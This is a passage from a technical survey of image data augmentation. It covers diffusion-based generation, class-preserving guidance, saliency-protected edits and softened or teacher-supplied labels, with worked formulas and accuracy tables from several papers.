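A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. Most of the methods below use Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image and follows a text prompt such as "a photo of a cat".

Augmentation with a diffusion model usually starts from a training photograph. The program adds noise up to some intermediate step, and the model then removes it, guided by a prompt that names the class. The edit strength is the fraction of the model's steps used. With 25 steps, a strength of 0.2 means adding and removing 5 steps' worth of noise, which barely changes the picture. At 0.9, little survives except a rough layout, so the class has to come from the prompt.

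In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this on small sets of photographs. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the originals and five edited copies of each.

| Dataset | No edited copies | Strength 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (25 photographs per class) | 49.95% | 54.96% | 58.70% | 65.38% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 per class) | 55.22% | 58.10% | 60.06% | 66.24% |
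| ImageNet-100 (250 per class) | 65.28% | 66.30% | 70.67% | 77.12% |

Stronger edits helped every time because the generator can already draw recognizable hamsters and thrones. It can't reliably draw a sage thrasher that differs from other small brown birds. On bird species, strong edits with the same generator often produced the wrong species or no recognizable bird, and a strength of 0.1 worked best. Fine-tuning the generator on the few available photographs made a strength of 0.9 usable. With five photographs per species, adding the generated images raised accuracy from 52.2% to 60.1%.

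### Guidance toward the class

At each step, the noise estimate shows how to change the pixels so that the picture becomes more probable, a direction written $\nabla \log p(x)$. By Bayes' rule, the direction towards probable pictures of class $y$ has two parts:

$$\nabla \log p(x|y) = \nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log p(y|x)$$

Guidance multiplies the second part by a scale $g$. Classifier guidance computes that part with a separate classifier. Classifier-free guidance needs only the generator, which it runs with and without the prompt to find the difference:

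$$\nabla \log p(x) + g\,\big[\nabla \log p(x|y) - \nabla \log p(x)\big]$$

At guidance strength $g = 1$ the model produces ordinary pictures of the class, and higher values favour pictures whose class is obvious. Guidance approximately multiplies each picture's probability by $p(y|x)^g$. Suppose a cat in plain view has $p(\text{cat}|x) = 0.95$, a half-hidden cat has 0.5, and both pictures are equally common. At $g = 1$ the first appears 1.9 times as often as the second. At $g = 2$ it appears 3.6 times as often, and at $g = 7$ about 89 times. Strong guidance makes the label more reliable by removing most of the cats that are hard to recognize.

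Edits that stay close to the original photograph can also add too little variety to improve accuracy much. Li and colleagues measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. For birds with five photographs per species, edits at a strength of 0.1 had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.05, and they left accuracy almost unchanged at 52.8%. Diff-Mix uses a fine-tuned generator to replace the bird in a photograph with one of another species. Its images had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.36, and accuracy rose to 63.4%.

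### DiffuseMix keeps half of the original

In 2024, Islam, Zaheer and colleagues, in *DIFFUSEMIX*, proposed to limit the damage from a bad edit by using only half of it. Their generator, InstructPix2Pix, edits a photograph according to a written instruction. The instructions resemble photo filters: "autumn", "snowy", "sunset", "watercolor art" and five others, none of which mentions the class. DiffuseMix joins one half of the original $x$ to the opposite half of the edited version $\hat x$, and then blends in a fractal pattern $F$:

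$$x' = 0.8\,\big[M \odot x + (1-M) \odot \hat x\big] + 0.2\,F$$

The mask $M$ is 1 in the half that comes from the original image and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-wise multiplication. The dividing line is either vertical or horizontal, and the half to keep is chosen at random.

Islam and colleagues call DiffuseMix label-preserving because it makes each training image from a single photograph, whereas Mixup and CutMix combine photographs, which can cover the object or make it unclear which label applies. DiffuseMix also always keeps part of the original photograph, and its instructions change how a scene looks rather than what it contains.

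The retained half doesn't always contain the object. If a cat sits on the left of the picture, one of the four masks keeps only the right half, so the cat appears only in edited form. Whether the label is still correct then depends entirely on the edit. An "autumn" tint leaves most cats recognizable as cats, but it could erase the difference between two bird species that differ mainly in plumage.

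The original results were good. The table shows accuracy for a PreActResNet-18 on the first two datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best earlier method in the comparison | DiffuseMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.23% | 64.63% | 65.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.33% | 81.20% | 82.50% |
| ImageNet | 75.97% | 77.88% | 78.64% |

The diffusion model accounts for only part of DiffuseMix's gain over standard training. PixMix, which blends fractals and similar patterns into images without a diffusion model, reached 77.40% accuracy on ImageNet, more than half of the way from standard training to DiffuseMix. DiffuseMix also trains with AugMix's divergence term, which rewards similar predictions across versions of an image.

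Later tests support the claim about labels better than the claim about accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced every real bird photograph with generated ones, so the originals could not correct for errors in the generated images. With five photographs per species, DiffuseMix reached 55.9% accuracy, above the 52.3% from real photographs alone. Diff-II, which generates whole images by blending two photographs of the same species, fell to 41.1%. Keeping half of the original image, as DiffuseMix does, evidently preserves much of the class. But DiffuseMix was the weakest of the six diffusion methods on all the datasets of common objects, and on CIFAR-100 its 58.6% was not clearly better than Mixup's 58.1%.

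### Deliberate Practice asks for uncertain images

DiffuseMix chooses its edits without regard to the classifier. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) introduces Deliberate Practice, which steers generation towards images on which the current classifier is uncertain. The classifier trains only on generated images, and real photographs serve only to measure its progress.

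The measure of uncertainty is $H(f_w(x))$, the entropy of the classifier's predicted class probabilities. At each denoising step, the method adds the gradient of this entropy to the usual direction:

$$\nabla \log p(x_t|y) + \omega\,\nabla_{x_t} H\big(f_w(\hat x_0)\big)$$

The classifier takes $\hat x_0$, the generator's current estimate of the finished image, as input because its predictions on the noisy $x_t$ would be meaningless. The number $\omega$ sets the strength of the guidance, and when it is zero, the generator produces its ordinary images of the class.

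Training goes as follows:

1. The generator makes a first set of images for every class, and the classifier starts training on them. For ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, this set had 130,000 images.
2. At regular intervals, the program measures the classifier's accuracy on real photographs.
3. When accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of checks, the generator makes new images with the entropy term, using the classifier as it is at that moment.
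4. The new images join the old ones, and training resumes on the enlarged set.
5. After the last addition, the learning rate falls and training ends.

On ImageNet-100, Deliberate Practice beat earlier work with less than a third as many generated images and a sixth as many training steps. On the full ImageNet, it needed an eighth as many images and 30% fewer steps. It also beat training on a fixed set of 13 million generated images while using about a tenth as many.

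The entropy term contains no label, so only the prompt keeps the class correct. The table shows how a cat-or-dog classifier might label four pictures that the generator produced for "cat".

| Picture | Probability of "cat" | Entropy | Loss with the label "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Half-hidden cat | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Animal halfway between a cat and a dog | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
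| Real dog, or a cat that looks like one to the classifier | 0.02 | 0.10 | 3.91 |

Entropy can't distinguish the half-hidden cat from the hybrid animal, although only the first still fits its label. Unlike a search for high loss, it doesn't reward the generator for turning the cat completely into a dog. But this means Deliberate Practice also doesn't favor images of cats that the classifier confidently mistakes for dogs, and the classifier would learn the most from those.

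Askari-Hemmat and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simple linear classifier, which learns more from each example if it trains on those near the boundary between classes. The theorem assumes that a fixed rule labels every example correctly, however close to the boundary it lies. It therefore explains why correctly labeled hard examples are valuable, but doesn't show whether a generator can produce them.

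### Protecting the class during generation

*HiGFA* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a classifier to pull images back towards their class, because a prompt for "red-winged blackbird" may produce a bird without the species' defining red shoulder patches. Three signals steer the generator: a text prompt for the scene, an outline taken from a real photograph, and a classifier for the fine details. The classifier is first trained on the original dataset.

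Early steps settle the layout and late steps fill in the details, so the classifier joins only for the late steps. From then on, its confidence $p$ in the intended class controls all three strengths:

$$g_{\text{text}} = g^0_{\text{text}}\,p, \qquad g_{\text{outline}} = g^0_{\text{outline}}\,p, \qquad g_{\text{class}} = g^0_{\text{class}}\,(1-p)$$

The superscript 0 marks the starting values. If the classifier's scale starts at 5, it is 4 at a confidence of 0.2, and the text and outline signals are at a fifth of their starting strength. At a confidence of 0.9, the classifier's scale is 0.5 and the other two signals are at 90% of their starting strength. Adjusting the scales matters because too high a classifier scale distorts the image, and the right scale differs between a bird against clear sky and one in a thicket. When the scales were fixed, accuracy fell sharply as the classifier's scale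 increased.

The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50-based classifier as the signals come in one by one. All rows also use flips and rotations.

| Signals steering the generated images | Aircraft | Cars | Birds | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 83.2% | 92.1% | 82.0% | 69.2% |
| Text | 83.8% | 91.9% | 78.9% | 63.5% |
| Text and outline | 85.3% | 92.5% | 80.2% | 66.6% |
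| Text, outline and classifier | 86.1% | 93.6% | 82.7% | 70.8% |

For birds and textures, adding images made without the classifier worsened results, while adding images made with it improved them slightly. This is strong evidence that lost class details caused the harm, although the results have no error bars. However, HiGFA isn't designed to make hard images, since its last steps push each image towards one that is easy for a classifier to classify. If the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the woodland behind the deer, the guidance may also add that shortcut instead of the markings.

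In *Beyond Cropping and Rotation*, Goldfeder, Kaliyur and colleagues (2026) search for a good sequence of edits instead of steering each image. Their method, EvoAug, arranges the edits in a binary tree. Each image starts at the root and takes a random path down the tree, with learned probabilities for each branch, and every node on the path applies its operation to the image. Four kinds of node redraw the image with a diffusion model that must respect the original's edges, segments, depth or colours. A fifth rotates the object by 15° with a model that infers its three-dimensional shape. Of the remaining two, one applies ordinary crops and colour changes, and the other does nothing.

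The trees evolve much as Volpi and Murino's sequences of operations do, with mutations that change a node's edit or a branch's probability. The score is normally a network's loss on real images kept out of training, so a tree that destroys the class should score badly. With only one photograph per class there is nothing to keep out. EvoAug then passes the edited images through a pretrained network and scores how they cluster:

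$$\alpha S - \frac{1-\alpha}{d}$$

The silhouette score $S$ is close to 1 when images of a class lie close together and far from other classes, and $d$ measures the average width of the clusters. Without the second term, the search favoured trees that hardly changed the images. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a tree with trivial edits ($S = 0.9$, $d = 0.1$) scores −4.55, while a tree with varied edits ($S = 0.6$, $d = 0.5$) scores −0.7. The formula thus rewards both consistency and diversity, but the pretrained network must be able to distinguish the classes.

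Goldfeder and colleagues report strong accuracy on tasks with few images per class and only small differences between classes. To make the tasks hard, they drew ten random sets of classes and kept the one on which an ordinary network scored lowest. That score is partly low by chance, so comparing against it would make any method look better than it is.

A generator that has learned a species from one photograph tends to draw the same picture whatever the prompt. Oh, Koh and Jeong (2026), in *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification*, address this with repulsive noise optimization, which changes the random noise before generation starts. For each starting noise $i$, the generator predicts a finished picture $\hat z_i$ from the desired prompt, such as a bird on a ledge by water. It also predicts pictures $\hat z^{\,a}_j$ from the plain prompt on which it learned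 the species. The method then adjusts the noise to make the two kinds of prediction less alike, by minimizing their average similarity over a batch of $B$ images:

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{sim}\big(\hat z_i,\, \hat z^{\,a}_j\big)$$

Repulsion does not take the class into account, and Oh and colleagues warn that too much of it may push images away from their class. A second component, reference attention, protects against this. During the later generation steps, a segmentation model locates the bird in the partly generated image, and the generator redraws that region using internal features from a real photograph of the species. The prompt still controls the background.

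On a bird dataset where some species have a single photograph, a ResNet-50 reached 56.09% accuracy with the two components together, compared with 53.59% with the best earlier method. In a test on flowers, the variety added by repulsion improved accuracy only when reference attention helped preserve the class. For flower classes with one photograph, accuracy was 64.4% with the fine-tuned generator alone. Adding only repulsion lowered it to 61.4%, adding only reference attention raised it to 69.1%, and adding both raised it to 72.0%.

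### Where generated images fall short

Li and colleagues found no method that was best everywhere, and on some tasks every method lowered accuracy. On a dataset of photographs of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, accuracy was 41.9% without generated images and between 32.9% and 39.0% with them, depending on the method. When the network only had to name the order, a much broader group, the best method reached 55.4%, against 55.0% without generated images. Accuracy rose for insects and fungi that stood out from their background and tended to fall for plants. On a medical dataset with 25 photographs of each type of blood cell, light edits raised accuracy from 77.7% to 86.7%, while Diff-Mix lowered it to 70.4% because the fine-tuned generator missed the subtle shapes and stains that distinguish the cells.

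Longer training may explain some of the large gains on common objects. On Caltech-101, adding images generated by the best method to the real ones raised accuracy from 50.0% to 76.1%, but it also made the training set six times as large and training almost four times as long. Randomly replacing real images with generated ones, which kept the set the same size, gave only 56.4%. Real photographs also helped much more than generated ones. Training on a fifth of the photographs with 20 generated versions of each gave 49.6%, while training on all the photographs with no generated versions gave 54.3%.

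Generators that make better-looking images don't solve the problem. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen generators, using only the class name as a prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's images and tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator.

| Source of the training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the same generator's images |
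|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline isn't perfectly steady, but the newest generator made by far the least useful images in this table. Its images of a class are so similar that a network learns to classify them almost perfectly but learns little about real photographs. Newer generators also follow prompts more faithfully, so a bare class name often produces a centred object on a plain or blurred background. Networks trained on real photographs recognized such images easily, so they would score well on Affinity.

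Prompting with detailed descriptions of real photographs restored much of the variety, but someone with those photographs could simply train on them. The descriptions did little to improve fine texture, which suffered more than overall shape. Part of that damage occurs before any generation. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues only compressed and reconstructed real photographs, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 does, accuracy from fine detail alone fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

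Starting from a real photograph helps only with familiar classes. Li and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion as editors and found almost no difference on common objects. For birds with five photographs per species, accuracy fell from 60.4% with version 1.5 to 48.7% with 2.1 and 44.7% with 3.5. The newer versions drew sharper birds but lost details such as head colour, and training with their images gave lower accuracy than training without generated images.

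In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested generative augmentation on photographs of simulated injuries on actors and dummies in disaster exercises, which are rare in generators' training data. They had 362 photographs of 211 subjects, with varied lighting, viewpoints and clutter, and expanded each class to 2,000 training images. Across five tasks, such as detecting severe bleeding, no generative method consistently beat AugMix, which takes very little compute.

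Some generators nearly copied the training photographs, and others produced impossible anatomy. The hardest failure to notice was a plausible but simplified injury, clean, well lit and facing the camera, which was easier to classify than a real one. Checking labels wouldn't catch this failure because the label is correct. The study shows that an image can be consistent with its label and still add nothing a classifier needs. It can't rule out a modest benefit, however, because the validation sets were small and the reported errors don't include the effect of choosing different subjects for them.

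### Filtering after generation or guiding it

Filtering and guidance can in principle produce the same images. If a filter keeps each picture with a probability proportional to $\pi(x)$, the pictures that remain have a probability proportional to $p(x)\,\pi(x)$. Guidance can aim for them directly by following:

$$\nabla \log p(x) + \nabla \log \pi(x)$$

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues derive their entropy term in this way. Guidance avoids generating images that a filter would discard. In their experiments, it used up to five times less compute than generating a large set and discarding the easy images, and it sometimes gave higher accuracy.

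Guidance and filtering behave differently in practice because guidance relies on the classifier's predictions about unfinished pictures. Lu and colleagues found that starting guidance too early disrupted the image, since the classifier's predictions about a half-formed picture mean little. Guidance also follows the classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does, so it may add faint patterns that change the prediction without changing what a person sees. A filter only selects from pictures that were generated without the classifier's influence, so there are fewer chances for the classifier to be fooled. Filtering also needs no gradient, so a person could do it instead of a classifier.

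A filter's weak point is how it scores images. Li and colleagues tried several scoring methods on generated images and removed the lowest-scoring share each time. The obvious method was to use the probability that a network trained on the real photographs assigned to each image's intended class. This worked poorly because the network had so few photographs to learn from that it often rejected unfamiliar but correct images, which were hard examples that would have improved the final classifier. Fixed classifiers also rejected unfamiliar but correct images among LAION-C's distorted photographs.

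CLIP, a general model of images and text, worked better as a filter on common objects, where it provided an independent check. But filtering also shrinks the training set, and on those datasets losing images often did more harm than removing bad ones did good. On birds, CLIP couldn't identify species reliably enough to filter by them. It worked better when used only to check whether the picture contained a bird, which removes complete failures but lets through birds of the wrong species. On aircraft, removing 10% of the images this way and using more varied prompts raised Diff-Mix's accuracy from 59.4% to 60.8%, though this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

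Guidance could also combine two classifiers. Deliberate Practice steers generation towards images on which the target model is uncertain, while HiGFA steers it towards images that a second classifier recognizes. Using both terms would apply TeachAugment's idea to a diffusion model. Suppose the target model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for both the half-hidden cat and the cat-dog hybrid. A teacher that gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.5 would favour the half-hidden cat. For rare species or injuries, though, the teacher would have to learn from the same few photographs as the other models.

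## Restoring lost content or softening the label

DCAug discards a strong transformation that has damaged an image too much. Other methods keep the transformed image and compensate for the damage, either by putting back the part of the original that shows the class or by making the label less certain.

### Protecting the salient region

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *KeepAugment*, use gradients to find the region to protect. Let $\ell_y$ be the logit of the labelled class. The saliency of pixel $(i,j)$ is the size of the gradient of $\ell_y$ at that pixel, taking the largest of the three colour values, and a region $S$ scores the sum over its pixels:

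$$I(S) = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \left|\frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

With Cutout, KeepAugment picks squares at random until one scores below the 60th percentile of all squares of that size, then covers it. With operations that change the whole image, it applies the operation and then pastes back a random square from the original that scores above the 60th percentile. On CIFAR-10 this square is 16 pixels wide and covers a quarter of the image's area, so if a shift pushes the cat out of the frame, the pasted square may still show its face.

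Protection helped most when Cutout was likely to hide the object. On CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.3% to 95.1% with 8-pixel squares but raised it from 94.9% to 95.6% with 24-pixel squares. The gain varied less with the magnitude of AutoAugment's operations: it was 0.4 points at the mildest and 0.5 at the strongest. On ImageNet, protection raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with AutoAugment from 77.6% to 78.0%.

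The choice of pasted region matters. When Gong and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 20th percentile, so that almost any square could qualify, the result was about the same as with plain RandAugment. Computing saliency roughly doubles training time, but computing it on a half-resolution copy of the image reduces the extra time to 11% for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 without losing accuracy.

A square of the original image pasted back into the augmented one can look out of place. *KeepOriginalAugment* (2024) argues that an untouched salient region doesn't match its altered surroundings, which disrupts the context. If the rest of the image has shifted, a cat's face, for example, may even appear twice.

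### Finding the pixels that change the answer

Yang, Yang and colleagues (*IPF-RDA*, 2025) raise a different objection, that saliency does not show what distinguishes one class from another. They altered CIFAR-10 images just enough to change a classifier's answer and compared the saliency maps before and after. For more than 98% of the images, the map changed by less than 1%.

A gradient can show which pixels matter even if it does not depend on the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 3 times the value of one pixel plus 0.1 times the value of another. The gradient is the same for every image, but it correctly shows that the first pixel matters more. A better reason to doubt KeepAugment's saliency maps is that they use the logit of only one class. A pixel that raises the scores for "cat" and "dog" equally has high saliency but does not help to tell them apart.

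IPF-RDA instead looks for the smallest set of pixels whose alteration makes a trained classifier give a wrong answer:

$$\min_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert_0 \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_{ij}| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \ne y$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ counts the altered pixels, and $\epsilon$ limits each change to about 3% of the colour range. Gradient descent cannot minimize a count, so a small network learns a mask $m$ whose values approach 0 or 1, and the search minimizes:

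$$L\big(f(x + \delta \odot m),\, y^*\big) + \mu\,\frac{\lVert m \rVert_1}{N}$$

The first term pushes the prediction towards another class $y^*$, and the second penalizes the fraction of the $N$ pixels used. On CIFAR-10, the search always succeeded and used an average of 164 of the 1,024 pixels.

Each selected pixel's importance is 1 divided by the size of its change, so a pixel altered by 2 brightness levels counts four times as much as one altered by 8. The rationale is that sensitive pixels need less change. But the search alters all the pixels together, so a small change may also mean that a pixel contributed little. IPF-RDA then protects squares much as KeepAugment does. For CutMix, it also weights the mixed label by the pasted patch's importance instead of its area, so a patch of empty sky from a dog photo adds little "dog" to the label.

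The table shows error rates with and without this protection. The Tiny-ImageNet networks started from ImageNet weights.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | with IPF-RDA | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | with IPF-RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 3.08% | 2.70% | 22.55% | 20.97% |
| AutoAugment | 2.99% | 2.57% | 29.75% | 23.42% |
| RandAugment | 3.06% | 2.48% | 24.13% | 23.82% |
| TrivialAugment | 2.29% | 2.23% | 24.40% | 19.86% |

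IPF-RDA's gains over TrivialAugment on CIFAR-10 were below 0.1 points for all six networks tested. Its gain over AutoAugment on the same dataset is also doubtful, because AutoAugment's original paper reports an error of 2.6% with the same kind of network, which is about what IPF-RDA reaches. The gains on Tiny-ImageNet are larger but very uneven, and the results are averages of three runs with no error bars.

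Yang and colleagues also tried choosing the pixels to protect by saliency from a pretrained network, or by corners from a standard detector that doesn't use class information. A ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 was 3.18% with their original choice of pixels, 3.52% with saliency and 3.66% with corners. Saliency's small advantage over corners is better evidence against it than the theoretical argument. The 3.18% matches the TrivialAugment run, where the error without protection was 3.23%. If all three variants used TrivialAugment, protecting salient regions was worse than protecting nothing.

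Preserving only the important pixels, without the squares around them, raised the error to 5.60%, above the 4.72% from basic crops and flips. The important pixels therefore help locate a region, but keeping them alone does not preserve the class.

Finding them takes 2.5 hours of processor time on CIFAR-100, once per dataset, compared with 4.3 hours to train a ResNet-18. Training usually takes up to about 3% longer, though in one case it took 9.6% longer. The method also repeats its classifier's mistakes, so it might protect the woodland behind a deer instead of the deer.

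### Lowering the label's confidence

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*, leave the damaged image alone and change its training target. Their starting point is a study in which people recognized objects well until about half of the object was hidden, after which accuracy fell quickly to chance. If $v$ is the share of the image still visible after a crop, the target probability for the labelled class is:

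$$p = 1 - (1 - p_{\min})(1-v)^k$$

The other classes share the remaining probability equally. The lowest value, $p_{\min}$, is the accuracy of random guessing, and $k = 2$ roughly matches the human curve. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the prediction equals the target. The best-performing version also multiplies the loss by $p$, so heavily cropped images count for less.

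Suppose a crop shifts a CIFAR-10 cat by 16 pixels sideways and 8 vertically. The visible share is $(16 \times 24)/(32 \times 32) = 0.375$, so $p = 1 - 0.9 \times 0.625^2 \approx 0.65$, and each of the other nine classes gets about 0.04. If the network gives "cat" 0.9 and divides the rest equally, the divergence is:

$$0.65\log\frac{0.65}{0.9} + 0.35\log\frac{0.35}{0.1} \approx 0.23$$

Multiplying by $p$ gives a loss of 0.15. The table gives the loss for the same prediction at other shifts. With an ordinary label, the loss would be 0.105 at every shift.

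| Shift in pixels | Visible share | Target for "cat" | KL divergence | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 16 and 8 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 24 and 24 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| 32 and 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.18 |

The frame in the last row is blank, and the network can bring its loss to zero by giving every class a probability of 0.1. Softened targets would therefore stop a search for high loss from returning to blank frames. Liu and colleagues did not test such a search; they used random crops.

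On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 had an error of 20.80% with standard crops. Increasing the maximum shift from 4 pixels to 16, with ordinary labels, raised the error by 2.19 points. Soft Augmentation lowered it to 18.31%, using mostly small shifts that can reach the full width. The same shifts with ordinary labels gave 20.26%, so the softer targets and weights account for most of the improvement. Fixed label smoothing, which takes the same amount of probability from every label, gave 19.47%. On ImageNet, Soft Augmentation reduced a ResNet-50's error from 22.62% to 21.66%, and to 21.27% when combined with RandAugment.

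The formula depends on how much of the picture is visible, not how much of the object. If the cat sits at the edge, the crop in the example may remove it completely, yet the target would still be 0.65. A single curve also ignores differences between classes. As Liu and colleagues point out, a few stripes can identify a tiger, while a small piece of a cloak could come from almost any garment.

### Targets supplied by a teacher

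Soft Augmentation requires no second network, because the program knows how much of the picture it has removed, but a teacher can set a separate target for each image. Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation*, keep the original label but add a term that pulls the student towards the predictions of a network trained beforehand:

$$-\log p_y + \lambda \sum_{c \in C_K} q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

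Here $p$ is the student's prediction, $q$ is the teacher's, and $C_K$ contains the teacher's $K$ most probable classes. If a shift removes most of a bee from the image, the teacher might divide its probability among several insect classes.

The original label still has a strong influence. If $\lambda = 1$ and the sum covers all classes, the loss for a single image is lowest when the student's prediction is the average of the label and the teacher's prediction. If augmentation ruins a cat image and the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, the loss is still lowest when the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.55.

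Wei and colleagues tested the method on badly damaged images, using a search space of shifts, shears and Cutout in which magnitude 10 destroys the whole image. They applied two operations to each image. The table shows a Wide-ResNet-28-10's error on CIFAR-100.

| Magnitude | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 18.4% | 19.5% | 22.4% | 31.6% | 55.1% |
| Labels and teacher | 18.0% | 17.6% | 19.9% | 27.0% | 48.0% |

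The teacher helped more as the damage grew, as one would expect if it were correcting labels. But from magnitude 3 upwards, the network still did worse than with no strong augmentation, so better targets reduced the harm from ruined images but didn't make them useful for training.

With AutoAugment's ordinary, milder policy, the teacher lowered the CIFAR-100 error from 17.1% to 16.2%. Part of this gain probably comes from the general benefit of learning from another network. When Wei and colleagues added 50 final epochs of training on unaltered images, the error was 16.8% without the teacher and 16.2% with the teacher in those epochs. On ImageNet, the method raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.9% to 85.5%.

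### Many transformations at once

In July 2025, Siedel and colleagues tested whether adaptive label smoothing, their term for softening a label according to the strength of the augmentation, also works for TrivialAugment. They gave each of its 11 operations with variable strength a curve relating strength to label confidence. One set of curves came from studies of human vision and left labels unchanged for operations no study covered. Another came from the accuracy of a classifier that had never trained on those operations. Others used the formula from Soft Augmentation, with confidence falling either to chance or to 0.7.

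The table shows accuracy for a Wide-ResNet-28-4 over five runs.

| Labels with TrivialAugment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.62 ± 0.16% | 80.20 ± 0.25% | 65.44 ± 0.28% |
| Fixed smoothing | 96.66 ± 0.07% | 80.30 ± 0.14% | 65.52 ± 0.18% |
| Human vision | 96.55 ± 0.12% | 80.16 ± 0.31% | 64.90 ± 0.69% |
| Classifier accuracy | 96.50 ± 0.17% | 79.70 ± 0.39% | 64.02 ± 0.48% |
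| Formula, down to chance | 96.42 ± 0.15% | 79.66 ± 0.17% | 63.95 ± 0.53% |
| Formula, down to 0.7 | 96.78 ± 0.08% | 80.37 ± 0.12% | 65.08 ± 0.37% |

No adaptive method clearly beat unchanged labels. Softening helped with individual operations, but the gain shrank as the researchers added more, and eventually became a loss. Softening only the three operations that had benefited most did not help either. When confidence fell to chance, accuracy on corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images dropped from 31.0% to 26.4%.

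Siedel and colleagues explain that varied distortions already regularize the network, or limit overfitting, so softer labels add little. They also suggest that too much uncertainty stops the network from learning to ignore the distortions. Some of the curves were certainly too severe. The formula treats the strongest rotation as leaving no information, although a cat rotated by 135° is still a cat. But the human curves did not help either, so severity cannot be the whole explanation. The benefit of softening disappears when operations are combined, even though the ruined images are still there. This suggests that much of the earlier gain came from regularization rather than from correcting wrong labels.

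This does not directly contradict the gains that Liu and colleagues found with RandAugment, because they softened labels only for the crop. When Siedel and colleagues did the same with TrivialAugment, accuracy rose from 65.44% to 66.54% on Tiny-ImageNet, but only from 80.20% to 80.50% on CIFAR-100. Weighting the loss by confidence improved Liu and colleagues' results by about half a point, but brought no benefit in Siedel and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which used a different network and shorter training.

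### When soft labels drift

Teacher labels can also introduce errors. *Hard Labels In!* (Cui, Tong and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in December 2025) studies dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. A teacher labels crops of the synthetic images in advance, and for ImageNet these labels take 28 gigabytes, while the images take 0.75. Storing labels for only a few crops saves space, but the teacher may mislabel a crop of a cat as a rabbit.

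Let $\hat p_s$ be the average of the teacher's predictions over $s$ random crops, $\bar p$ the average over all possible crops, and $e_y$ the hard label, with probability 1 for the labelled class. The expected squared error is:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat p_s - e_y\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - e_y \rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{s}$$

$\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the predictions across crops. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on half the crops and 0.3 on the other half, and the remaining probability goes to "rabbit". The first term is 0.32 and the variance is 0.18, so the error is 0.50 with one crop and 0.34 with ten. With one crop, the label gives "rabbit" the higher probability half the time.

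As a remedy, the student trains on the stored soft labels, then on hard labels, then on the soft labels again. With ten synthetic images per ImageNet class, this helped most when few soft labels were available.

| Stored soft labels per class | Soft labels only | Soft, hard, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.1% | 30.3% |
| 100 | 27.9% | 35.6% |
| 300 | 42.0% | 43.0% |

This fits the formula, but the hard-label stage also draws new crops at every step and mixes images with CutMix, so some of the gain may come from new views rather than corrected labels. The "hard" labels are also heavily smoothed, with about 0.2 of the probability on the named class, although strictly hard labels still gave 35.0% in the middle row.

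In one comparison, training with soft labels alone gave 26.9% accuracy. Adding the two losses at equal weight lowered this to 5.9%, while using them in separate stages raised it to 43.5%. Wei and colleagues had added similar losses with good results, but their teacher model labelled new copies of real photographs throughout training, while the later study reused a few stored labels for synthetic images.

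A deeper disagreement is over whether the label should describe the original image or the augmented one. Cui and colleagues measure drift from the label of the whole image. If a crop of an ox photo shows only the barn, the teacher's "barn" label counts as drift, even though it is correct for the crop. Restoring the original label helps when the teacher misclassifies a crop of a cat's ear, but it mislabels a crop that no longer contains the ox.

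### Repairing an image or rejecting it

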